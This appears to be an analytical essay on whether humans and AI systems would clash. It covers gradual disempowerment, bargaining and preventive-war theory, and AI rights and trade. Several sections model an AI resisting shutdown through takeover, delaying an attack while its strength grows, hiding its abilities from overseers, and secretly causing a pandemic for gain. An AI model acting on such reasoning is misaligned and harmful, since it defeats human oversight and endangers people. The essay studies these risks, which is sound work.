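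However, this loop could run in either direction. Prosperous and well-organised citizens can elect governments that protect their income, which keeps them prosperous and well organised. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore holds only if competition pushes harder towards replacing people than voters and owners push against it. They give good reasons to expect this competitive pressure but do not measure its strength.

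*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants can distort their users' beliefs and choices, points out that people will probably compete at first against teams of humans and AI, rather than against AI working alone. If such teams win because they are faster, their AI could gradually steer important work away from what the people in them value, even though a person still signs every document.

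In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain why reversing the dependence on AI would become harder at each stage. AI first writes emails and does routine office work. Companies then need more AI to keep up with AI-run competitors, so the systems come to manage projects, then departments, then supply chains too complex for any person to follow. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually nobody can switch the systems off without cutting off the income everyone lives on. Like Warwick, they add that no army could safely give up its machines while its rivals kept theirs.

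Human supervision can shrink as AI use grows, even if the rules and the number of inspectors stay the same. Suppose ten people in a purchasing office can each check 50 orders a day. While the office places 500 orders a day, they check them all. When AI raises the number to 5,000, they can check one in ten, and at 50,000 they can check one in a hundred. The office can restore full checking only by using AI to check AI, which deepens its dependence, or by returning to 500 orders a day, which would ruin it if its rivals did not do the same.

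Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on machines to dependence on a power grid, which nobody can shut down without enormous harm. The comparison is less alarming than they intend, because people may be unable to do without a grid and still control it. Their point about lost skills and growing complexity is more serious.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much influence people still have, limiting what AI may decide alone, taxing AI revenue and building tools that help citizens follow and shape decisions. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the whole process. They think that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough, because the designers' own institutions might drift away from human interests.

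### Would some people stay in charge?

That last claim has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) argues that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. People who stop earning wages may still own shares. If AI systems are property and earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it at more than 50% and distribute the revenue to people. Wealth would be very unequal, because only a small fraction of people own much capital, but it would still belong to humans.

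He makes a similar point about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money decide what sells. Those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. On the state, he asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if AI were aligned. They are few, would have truthful and very capable advisers, and would badly want to keep their power. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

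In the discussion below Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that shares are worth something only while a state enforces property rights, so people without wages would depend on the state even more than they do now. Someone who lives entirely on dividends could not earn back lost savings, as a worker can. Kulveit also argued that money gives less control over culture than Davidson supposes, because culture shapes what people want to buy. As an example, Kulveit cited anonymous accounts on X that influence what Elon Musk thinks, some of them run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money.

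Kulveit's main answer is that people can hold an office without holding power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit thinks a government's AI systems would serve the government as an institution rather than the people at the top of it, who might end up approving whatever the systems produced. Davidson replied that those people would foresee this and change the AI's goals.

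The royal example also counts against Kulveit's view. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that English kings fought to keep their power. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to govern against Parliament. Later kings gave way more peacefully because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. Duvenaud gives a better example in the same interview. The English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had all the political connections, yet mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. This happened without violence, and they kept their titles and many of their houses.

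Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit means AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson expects aligned AI to warn its users that they are about to lose everything and help them agree on how to prevent it. Duvenaud accepts that such help might be enough, but worries that races to the bottom will remain hard to avoid because competition happens at so many levels. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treating gradual disempowerment as what would normally happen even after AI has been successfully aligned to users and developers. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

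Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the view he was criticising. In it, about twenty leading AI companies sell systems that do not seek power but do not fully serve their users' interests. The systems give each user an advantage over other people, so nearly everyone uses them, and people adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable. They come to prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them what they are losing. Eventually the systems use more than 99% of the resources they handle for worthless ends. Davidson found this coherent but unlikely. It requires AI misaligned enough to waste nearly everything but aligned enough never to seize power, and he doubts that this state would last for years while millions of AI systems worked on improving alignment.

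His objections are strongest against the claim that every human being would lose power. They offer little reassurance to most people, whose lives could feel much the same whether a few dozen others control the machines or nobody does. The difference is that a few dozen people can be persuaded, outvoted or overthrown, at least for as long as they rely on other people to protect them.

### Would people let it happen?

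Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, asks what social process would take a society all the way to catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People in these scenarios mostly watch, whereas historically people have interpreted what was happening to them, found others who agreed and acted.

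English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. Jedlička expects AI to divide people similarly, into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work, status or freedom because of it. Many of the losers would be skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI. People also tend to push back when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value, though others will grow attached to AI companions and defend them.

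Countries would not all follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protection for workers, while China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. Jedlička therefore expects the future to branch, rather than the whole world gradually losing control in the same way. In one possible branch, which he calls a "social singularity", fear of very powerful AI leads people to act on such a large scale that they change or stop its development before it arrives.

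This is a real gap in the gradual story, but the examples only partly fill it. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička notes that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates some of the objection. It argues that people may notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because the institutions they would use are changing too, and that AI-run security forces could suppress a revolution. Jedlička concedes that people might lose control permanently even while living peacefully with AI.

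Davidson makes a more encouraging point about timing. A sudden takeover gives people one chance to prevent it, whereas a slow decline lets them study the problem as it develops and use better AI to solve it. That holds only if people can see the early damage and still undo it. In the purchasing office, the inspectors would notice at once that they were checking fewer orders, but they might not learn for years whether the unchecked ones were bad.

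### Is the fight avoided or only delayed?

If people can lose control through gradual disempowerment, a clash is not inevitable, though one could still happen along the way. Gradual disempowerment changes every term in the earlier condition for a worthwhile fight, *p* × *L* > *D*. The harm *L* grows as people lose influence, but so does *D*, what people would lose by going back. Meanwhile *p*, the chance of winning, falls as AI takes over the police and the army.

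Suppose, with invented figures, that early on *L* is 10, *p* is 90% and *D* is 12. The expected benefit of fighting is 9, which is less than *D*, so people complain but don't fight. Some years later *L* is 40, *p* is 60% and *D* is 20, so the expected benefit is 24 and exceeds *D*. Later still *L* has reached 90, but *p* has fallen to 10% and *D* has risen to 60. People then have far more reason to resist than before, but almost no hope of succeeding. They would fight only in the middle period, and they might not fight even then. If the owners of AI had shared enough of the gains to keep *L* at 30, the expected benefit would have been 18, still less than the *D* of 20.

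So under the gradual view, a clash is not inevitable, though conflict is still possible. Critics of this view are probably right that many people would resist, especially if they lost their income faster than governments replaced it. Most of that resistance would target other people, such as the owners of AI companies and the officials who protect them. It would become a clash in the sense used here only if AI systems knowingly took part, for instance by guarding data centres against a crowd.

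The calculation also leaves out the motive for preventive war, which could lead citizens to act while life under the machines is still pleasant.

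## The view that growing AI power makes war more likely

Fear of future weakness can lead two sides to war even if they get on well enough today. Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this idea in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* to people and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and conflicting goals. He points out that most conflicts of interest never become violent, because fighting is destructive. But he thinks war between people and AI is unusually likely, because much of what normally helps enemies make peace would be missing. He uses "war" to mean large-scale, sustained violence, which is narrower than a clash, since a clash need not be violent.

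### Why most disputes end in a bargain

Goldstein builds on a theory of war between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two governments that know they would both lose something by fighting don't strike a deal beforehand.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20% of the prize. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any split that gives both more than 0.4, such as 0.45 and 0.55, is better for both than war. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 0.72 and the other only 0.08. The weaker side will get a bad deal, but there are still deals that both prefer to fighting.

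Conflicting aims are therefore not enough to explain a war. Fearon's result requires a prize that the two sides can divide, and most disputes meet this condition because one side can pay the other or give way on something else. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even two sides that want something indivisible could draw lots for it with the same odds as a war, and the winner would get it undamaged.

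Fearon gives two main explanations for why the two sides fail to find a deal or to keep it. Each side may have secrets about its strength or resolve and reasons to lie about them. Or the two may face a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both would prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it.

### Disagreement about who would win

Too much optimism can make a bargain impossible. In the example, each side wants a share of at least 0.8 times its own estimate of its chance of winning. If both estimate 60%, their demands add up to 0.96 of what is at stake, so they can still agree. If both estimate 70%, their demands add up to 1.12, which is more than there is to share. With the 0.8 multiplier, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

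Goldstein expects people and AI systems to misjudge each other badly. Scores on a multiple-choice test don't measure a system's chance of winning a war. People have never fought a war against AI systems, and biological weapons would not harm software. AI systems often behave unpredictably in new settings, and even their makers have little insight into how the systems reach their goals.

All this makes the outcome hard to predict, but both sides could be equally unsure, and uncertainty gives a cautious side more reason to settle. Goldstein replies that AI systems may analyse the same facts differently, and that people are likely to be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI will never be more than a docile servant puts the human chance of winning at 100% and wants 80% of the prize. An AI system that considers the odds even wants 40%. They cannot agree because these shares add up to more than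 the whole prize.

Fearon explains why the two sides don't simply share what they know. Bluffing can win a better deal, and a side may lose its advantage by revealing it. If an AI system pointed to a flaw to prove that it could shut down a power grid, engineers would fix the flaw. People also risk losing an advantage by revealing it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, adds that if people would halt any AI that looked too capable, a capable AI has reason to hide its ability, whatever its aims.

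### Power shifts and preventive war

The other danger is a *power shift*, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a conflict. If people expect AI to become much stronger, they may have reason to fight while they still have a good chance of winning, and better information would not remove this danger.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in every period, and a war would destroy 20% of it in that period and every later one, leaving the rest to the winner. People have a 50% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance from the next period on. The figures are invented, but the reasoning follows Fearon's.

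If people fight now, they can expect 0.4 in every period. If they settle, they can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the current period. After that, the AI system is strong enough to offer them only what they could expect from a war they would probably lose, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a period. With one later period, fighting now is worth 0.8 to people and settling is worth up to 1.08, so they settle. With two later periods, fighting is slightly better, at 1.2 against at most 1.16, and with five it is much better, at 2.4 against at most 1.4.

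This war leaves both sides worse off than an even split would. Over six periods, each side's expected payoff is 2.4 from fighting and 3 from an even split. People would accept the even split if they could count on it. But from the second period on, the AI system could cut their share from 0.5 to 0.08, and accepting would still be their best option.

In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. This can happen even if the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly and agree on who is stronger. An accurate test of AI capabilities could therefore make war more likely by convincing the declining side that its chances of winning are about to collapse.

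The outcome also depends on who benefits when the two sides avoid a later war. The figure of 0.08 assumes that the AI system makes a final offer and keeps everything that peace saves. If people kept the saving instead, they would have to give the AI system only the 0.72 it could expect from fighting, which would leave them 0.28 a period. War and peace would then be equally good for people with five later periods, and war would be better only with six or more.

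Powell gives a simple test for this more favourable case when both sides care a great deal about the future. The bargain fails if the fall in the declining side's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, is greater than the share that war destroys. Here 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2, so the bargain fails. If people's chance fell by only 20 percentage points, the result would be 0.16 and peace would hold. Powell concludes that the dangerous shifts are large and rapid.

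Dependence on machines still discourages fighting, because it would make a war more destructive. In the example with five later periods, when the AI system makes the offers, people would prefer to settle only if war destroyed more than 60% of the prize. Whether a preventive war becomes more likely therefore depends on which grows faster, AI power or dependence.

### How often does fear of decline lead to war?

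The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more careful about the most famous case, arguing that German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk a war because they feared Russia's growing army. But this fear did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

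Other cases did not lead to war. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. That strike was more like bombing a data centre than fighting all AI. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, it might drive the United States to war. Powell takes this as a sign that Eisenhower was considering an attack before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, but the United States never launched one.

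The political science article *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why a particular crisis ends in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The theory can therefore support the claim that a power shift makes war more likely, but not that it makes war certain.

### Why AI could bring an unusually fast shift

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power towards AI. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and companies can profit from using more. Some abilities appear suddenly. And AI increasingly helps to improve AI, which could accelerate progress. A faster shift leaves the declining side less time to find allies, build up its own strength or reach an understanding.

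Some bargains that people and AI might want to make would themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more, and war followed. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining over an off-switch or over an AI's right to improve itself. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, and allowing it to improve itself would weaken people in the same way. He sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement shifts some power.

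The view that growing AI power makes war more likely is too pessimistic if the power shifts in small steps. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that also makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. People might likewise allow AI systems one modest upgrade at a time and check the results before allowing the next. This approach would fail if AI ability jumped suddenly. Even if it worked, people could end up giving away their position through concessions that were each too small to fight over, which is close to what those who fear gradual disempowerment expect.

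A rising power can also protect itself by limiting its own strength. In the example, the AI system would do better to stay weak enough for people to trust it than to fight a war at even odds. But the limit has to last, because one that the system could later remove gives people little assurance.

Governments also face this problem with each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers rivals of the United States who fear that American AI will soon threaten their survival and who might attack first. The United States could promise restraint, but its leaders or their aims may change, and penalties for breaking the promise that look large today may seem trivial to a country with overwhelming power. Patell and Guest think a credible promise would be very hard to make if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain such power. It would be easier if rivals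 doubted that AI could deliver the advantage, or that the United States would use it to destroy them.

The same uncertainty might restrain people considering an attack on AI. But promises by AI systems could be even less reliable than those of governments, because developers can retrain or replace a system within months.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would go once it started. China and the United States confined their fighting in the Korean War to Korea, and countries at war have often refrained from using gas or nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies find such limits through *focal points*, conspicuous options that each side expects the other to choose. For example, people who win a prize if they all pick the same number without talking tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians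 can be a focal point.

In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory, so people could not protect their own by agreeing to spare those of the AI systems. Data centres may also be in human cities, where attacking them would kill people.

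Fearon doubts that this kind of game would give two sides much trouble, because they could talk to each other. But a side that planned a total war would also promise to hold back, since it gets 0.3 if the other side believes the promise and only 0.1 if it doesn't. Goldstein's concern therefore still holds, though it is a stronger reason to think a war would be terrible than to think one would happen.

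### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce misjudgement, Goldstein recommends better tests of abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. To prevent sudden power shifts, he would limit how fast AI improves and restrict the use of AI to improve other AI. To create focal points, he would separate military from civilian AI and perhaps give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also borrows a 1950s idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who wanted rival powers to publish "price lists" for attacks. In Goldstein's version, each human city might correspond to a cluster of computers.

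He also suggests letting AI systems own property and make contracts, because trade makes war more expensive. He would let them take part in existing democracies or form a democratic state, because democracies almost never fight each other. Finally, he suggests building AI systems that think very differently from one another, so that it is harder for them to combine against people.

Several of these remedies conflict with one another. A territory full of data centres and power stations would provide a clear border, but it would also make AI systems less dependent on people and harder to defeat. AI systems that reason like people may be easier to bargain with, but the more alike they are, the more easily they can coordinate with one another.

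Of the possible remedies, limiting the growth of AI power deals most directly with the commitment problem. By Powell's test, if war would destroy 20% of the prize, the limit would have to keep people's chance of winning from falling by more than 25 percentage points. Nobody can measure that chance nearly precisely enough. Companies are also expanding AI's power, as Anthropic's growing use of AI in its own research shows.

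### When would an AI system gain from attacking?

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models the problem from the AI system's side. The system earns a reward of 1 for each step it runs. Its discount factor, *g*, measures its patience. If *g* is 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 99% as much as a reward now. At each step, people permanently shut the system down with probability *s*.

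The system can instead confront people at a one-time cost *C*, which removes the risk of shutdown forever. Its gain from doing so immediately, compared with never doing it, is

gain = *g*/(1 − *g*) − *C* − 1/(1 − *g*(1 − *s*)).

Here *g*/(1 − *g*) is the value of running forever after a takeover, given that the takeover uses up the present step. The value of cooperating until somebody shuts the system down is 1/(1 − *g*(1 − *s*)). With a discount factor *g* of 0.99 and a shutdown risk *s* of 1% per step, a takeover is worth 99 before subtracting the losses from confrontation, and cooperation is worth 50.25. Confrontation is therefore worth more than cooperation if those losses are less than 48.75 steps of reward.

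Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt instead ends in shutdown and a payoff of zero, the system gains from trying only if its chance of success is greater than 50.25/99, or about 51%, even if nothing is deducted for making the attempt. The table adds this threshold, and a case with a lower shutdown risk, to Saklakov's figures.

| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating | Value of a free, certain takeover | Highest cost at which a certain takeover pays | Chance of success needed if trying is free |
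|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | never pays | never pays |

An impatient system doesn't attack even when it faces a high risk of shutdown, because it cares little about the future it would gain by attacking. A patient system's motive to attack comes from the threat of shutdown. When that risk falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, the system needs a 92% chance of success before an attack is worthwhile. Rarely using the off-switch would therefore make an attack less attractive, but people need to use it when a system goes wrong.

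The model also assumes that the system gets as much reward without people as it did with them. If people make its chips and repair its power stations, it will get less after a takeover. Even if success were certain and the takeover itself involved no losses, the system would gain only if it could keep more than about 51% of its reward without human help, the same threshold as before. A system with an 80% chance of success that could keep 60% of its reward would expect only 48% (0.8 × 0.6) of what a perfect takeover would bring, so it would do better to cooperate. Dependence on people can therefore deter an attack even by a system that cares nothing for them.

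This protection weakens as AI becomes more powerful, but the system may still have reason to wait. In Saklakov's model, waiting never helps, because success is certain from the start. Suppose instead that a fully independent system with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk has a 60% chance of success if it attacks today and a 95% chance if it attacks in ten steps. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 99, or about 59. Cooperating for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 86, allowing for the risk of shutdown in between. The system would rather wait while its power grows, so people are under pressure to act early. A long period of good behaviour would then be weak evidence that a system is safe.

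Saklakov adds a human authority that can either trust the system or shut it down first. He concludes that peace is stable only if the system would lose by attacking, because otherwise people will foresee the attack and shut it down first. This conclusion is too strong when the system would neither gain nor lose, since it then has no particular reason to attack. When the system would gain, the conclusion still depends on leaving out bargaining. People could offer to shut the system down less often, for example, and the system could offer to accept inspections.

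Fearon rejected explanations of this kind for wars between states, because they don't show why a side that expects to gain from fighting couldn't get a better deal without it. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise criticises a one-turn game in which attack and surrender are the only options, because people could show over time that they are willing to cooperate. But it also warns that people will be unable to enforce any arrangement once AI surpasses them. Saklakov's model is therefore more useful for showing what might tempt a system to attack than for proving that war must follow, and only shutdown experiments can show whether real systems respond to such temptations.

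### Would a much stronger AI need to bargain?

Goldstein's argument leaves out AI systems that are vastly stronger than people, because such systems would lose almost nothing in a conflict and so would have little reason to offer anything to avoid one. Similarly, Goldstein says, people don't negotiate with ants before building on an anthill. In a passage that Mohseni quotes, Salib and Goldstein say that the most capable systems "may simply not need anything from humans".

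Goldstein thinks that human-level power covers a wide range of abilities. If he is wrong, AI could pass through that range in months, which might leave people little time to strike a bargain or start a war. Even so, the prospect of a much stronger AI could lead people to attack before it arrived. After it arrived, a takeover might meet too little resistance to count as a war.

### Are there really two sides?

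The calculations above treat humanity as one player and AI as another. Goldstein defends this simplification by arguing that AI systems could fight without a government. They could begin with strikes against the companies that use them, pool money online and later set up forces to protect themselves. They could also fight from within existing countries, as rebels do in civil wars. He thinks the number and organisation of the AI systems matter less than their incentives.

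But those incentives also depend on how AI systems are organised. If half of the most capable systems worked faithfully for people, a general increase in AI power would strengthen both sides, and people's chance of winning might hardly fall. Saklakov is less hopeful about a world with several AI systems. He conjectures, without proof, that a single system that stood to gain from a takeover could draw all the others into conflict, and that two misaligned systems might each try to seize power first.

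People are divided too, which can make war more or less likely. Powell shows that a ruling group may choose a war that is bad for its country if fighting improves the group's chances of staying in power. A government afraid of losing office might attack AI systems that most citizens would rather keep. Goldstein worries that leaders could use these systems as scapegoats for lost jobs.

However, a preventive war against AI as a whole would require rival governments and companies to give up their most useful systems at the same time. Humanity has no single government that could decide to risk such a war, as Germany's could in 1914, so people could watch their chances decline for years without acting together.

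## The view that mutual need will keep the peace

A war between people and AI systems would destroy part of what they were fighting over. It would also end any trade between them, and some writers think the value of that trade could keep the peace even if AI systems cared nothing for people. They rely on *exchange mutualism*, a relationship that benefits both sides because each needs what the other supplies. They therefore have to explain what people could still supply to machines that do every job better.

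### Why a better worker still hires a worse one

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith answers with *comparative advantage*, the principle that workers should do the jobs that require them to give up the least valuable other work. Suppose an AI with a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same appointment. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but it gives up $2,000 of engineering for every hour it spends with patients, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human.

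The argument from comparative advantage holds however good AI becomes, as long as AI is short of something that people don't need. Computing power meets this condition, since human brains don't run on chips, but energy does not, because people need it too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the city land and human time they took up had become more valuable for other purposes, so people stopped keeping most of them. Smith accepts that AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He thinks chips are more likely to stay the bottleneck, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But he also wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy, so even this hopeful account relies partly on people still being able to pass and enforce such laws.

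Comparative advantage does not determine how much the work will pay. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep an advantage in a few tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. In Smith's example, the AI needs a fifth of its computing power to match an hour of the human doctor's work, which is worth $200. If all the computing power costs $2,000, that fifth costs $400, so the human is worth hiring at any wage up to $200. If the total price fell to $500, the AI could do the same work for $100, and nobody would pay the human more than that. Smith expects the price of computing power to stay high because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. That is possible, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* is right that no economic law keeps wages above what it costs to live.

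Smith also assumes that people own the AI and collect its profits. He lists AI systems demanding to own their means of production as a concern, but others propose giving them that ownership.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein is the philosopher who fears that war with AI is unusually likely. Under current law, an AI system belongs to its maker, who can delete it, retrain it or take anything it earns. A system with its own goals therefore has little to lose by resisting.

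They describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. If people and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems a right not to be switched off or mistreated would be an unreliable remedy, because it takes from people whatever it gives to AI. Suppose people go on exploiting AI systems but hand back part of the 5,000 that exploitation is worth. The systems will accept this only if they get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting back, and people will prefer it to leaving AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A split of 1,500 and 3,500 meets both conditions, but if exploitation were worth only 3,999,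 no split would meet both. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right whenever it became a burden, and AI systems would know this.

Trade differs because it creates value that both sides can share. If a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6, a sale at 3 leaves both better off. Courts make such sales safe by penalising anyone who takes the goods or the money without keeping their side of the deal. Courts could not enforce a contract not to start a war, since the winner might destroy them, but they could enforce millions of small deals, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

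This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would, in general, only increase the number of deals needed. That is wrong for a side that values a reward one deal later at 99% of a reward now. For that side, an endless series of deals worth 3 each is worth only 300 today, and each deal would have to be worth more than 50 for trading to beat an attack. The argument therefore works only if the gains from each deal are very large or the parties are very patient, and in Saklakov's model of shutdown, patience also makes a takeover attractive.

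Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side will trade only if it expects the other to do the same, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice when the other side is more than about 17% likely to trade. If it is worth 5,100, that likelihood has to be more than about 91%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help with this too, by signalling that people intend to trade.

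Property could also make AI systems more dangerous, since they could spend their earnings on weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would take rights away from systems that did this, and they would not grant AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. They argue that fines and other penalties would begin to work once AI systems had property to lose.

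People who hold this view think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it gained more from fighting than from peace. It would need to win with little loss and almost no risk, and before people could destroy the things it wanted. People might even build a system to destroy those things automatically after a takeover, much as the Soviet "Dead Hand" was designed to launch nuclear missiles if the country's leaders were killed.

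Their account of trade has the same weak point as Smith's. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it will pay people to look after its servers so that it can spend its computing power on primes. But if it is short of electricity, it will do the repairs itself and cut off people's supply. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might solve the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors. It might, but a system that can always use more of everything will soon run short of something else, possibly something people need to live.

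### Why an AI might prefer a job to a rebellion

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett makes a similar case from the AI's side, using the stock example of a system that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At roughly human ability, such a system would be foolish to steal or fight, because people might catch it and switch it off, and it would then make no paperclips. If it could own property, it could earn money and buy them. Barnett expects few goals to require harming people for its own sake. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that misaligned systems will campaign for legal rights and take jobs rather than try to overthrow governments.

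In the discussion of Barnett's proposal, a critic replied that owning property does not remove an AI system's incentive to cheat. A system that uses its property to make paperclips might make even more if it also secretly started a pandemic. Suppose the pandemic would double the system's wealth, but there was a 40% chance that it would be caught and lose everything. On average it would end up with 1.2 times its original wealth, so a system indifferent to risk would go ahead. Barnett had cited Fearon's argument that two sides can usually find a bargain better than fighting. The critic said that the bargain in this case would be extortion, and that the system could soon ask for more.

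The critic added that people rarely look for such schemes because they badly want to fit in, a trait that AI systems may not share. The reply in the same discussion was that people avoid them because they seldom work, and that cheating spreads when it succeeds. If that is right, preventing cheating depends more on policing than on character. The policing would have to be extremely good where a single successful scheme could kill millions, and a right to own property does not improve it.

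### What trade has done for peace between states

People made the same argument about countries long before applying it to AI. Trading partners lose customers and suppliers when they fight, so trade should make war less attractive. John Oneal and Bruce Russett tested this on pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992 and found that conflict was less likely between pairs that traded more. Salib and Goldstein cite this work and a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as linked it to conflict.

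A two-to-one majority is encouraging, but it is hard to tell cause from effect in these studies, because merchants avoid countries where they expect a war. Salib and Goldstein also cite findings that are better evidence of cause, including two from India and Israel. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace, though the trial did not measure fighting.

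The best-known counterexample is 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war although each was among the other's most important trading partners. Trade made the war more costly, but it did not remove Germany's fear of Russia's growing army.

The political scientist Dale Copeland offered a way to reconcile such cases in his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*. He argued that the risk of war depends less on how much countries trade now than on how much they expect to trade later. A country that relies on imports has good reason to keep the peace while it expects them to continue, but if it expects to lose them, the same reliance gives it a reason to seize what it needs before it grows too weak. In 1941 Japan got most of its oil from the United States. After the Americans cut off the supply that summer, Japan attacked them in December and went on to capture the oil fields of the Dutch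 East Indies.

Copeland's argument suggests that an AI system dependent on human power stations would be safest to live with if it expected the electricity to stay on. A system that expected a shutdown would be in something like Japan's position. This supports Salib and Goldstein's wish to give AI systems better prospects, but it also means that peace could break down while both sides still needed each other, if either expected that need to end.

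The analogy is weakest on what the winner of a conflict would want. *AGI and war* observes that most of the value in today's economy goes to people for their work, so a conqueror who killed them would lose most of that value. No country has been able to replace another's whole population with something cheaper. The research on trade therefore applies mainly to a period in which AI still needs a lot of human work, and very little to what happens afterwards.

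### How much an AI would pay for human help

Mohseni tries to work out when that period ends. The test is whether both sides are better off than they would be without each other, which for people means better off than before AI. Bargaining doesn't guarantee this, because it only ensures that each side gets at least what it would have if the talks failed. If AI could take people's land and energy when talks failed, people might accept a peaceful deal that left them worse off than if they had never built it.

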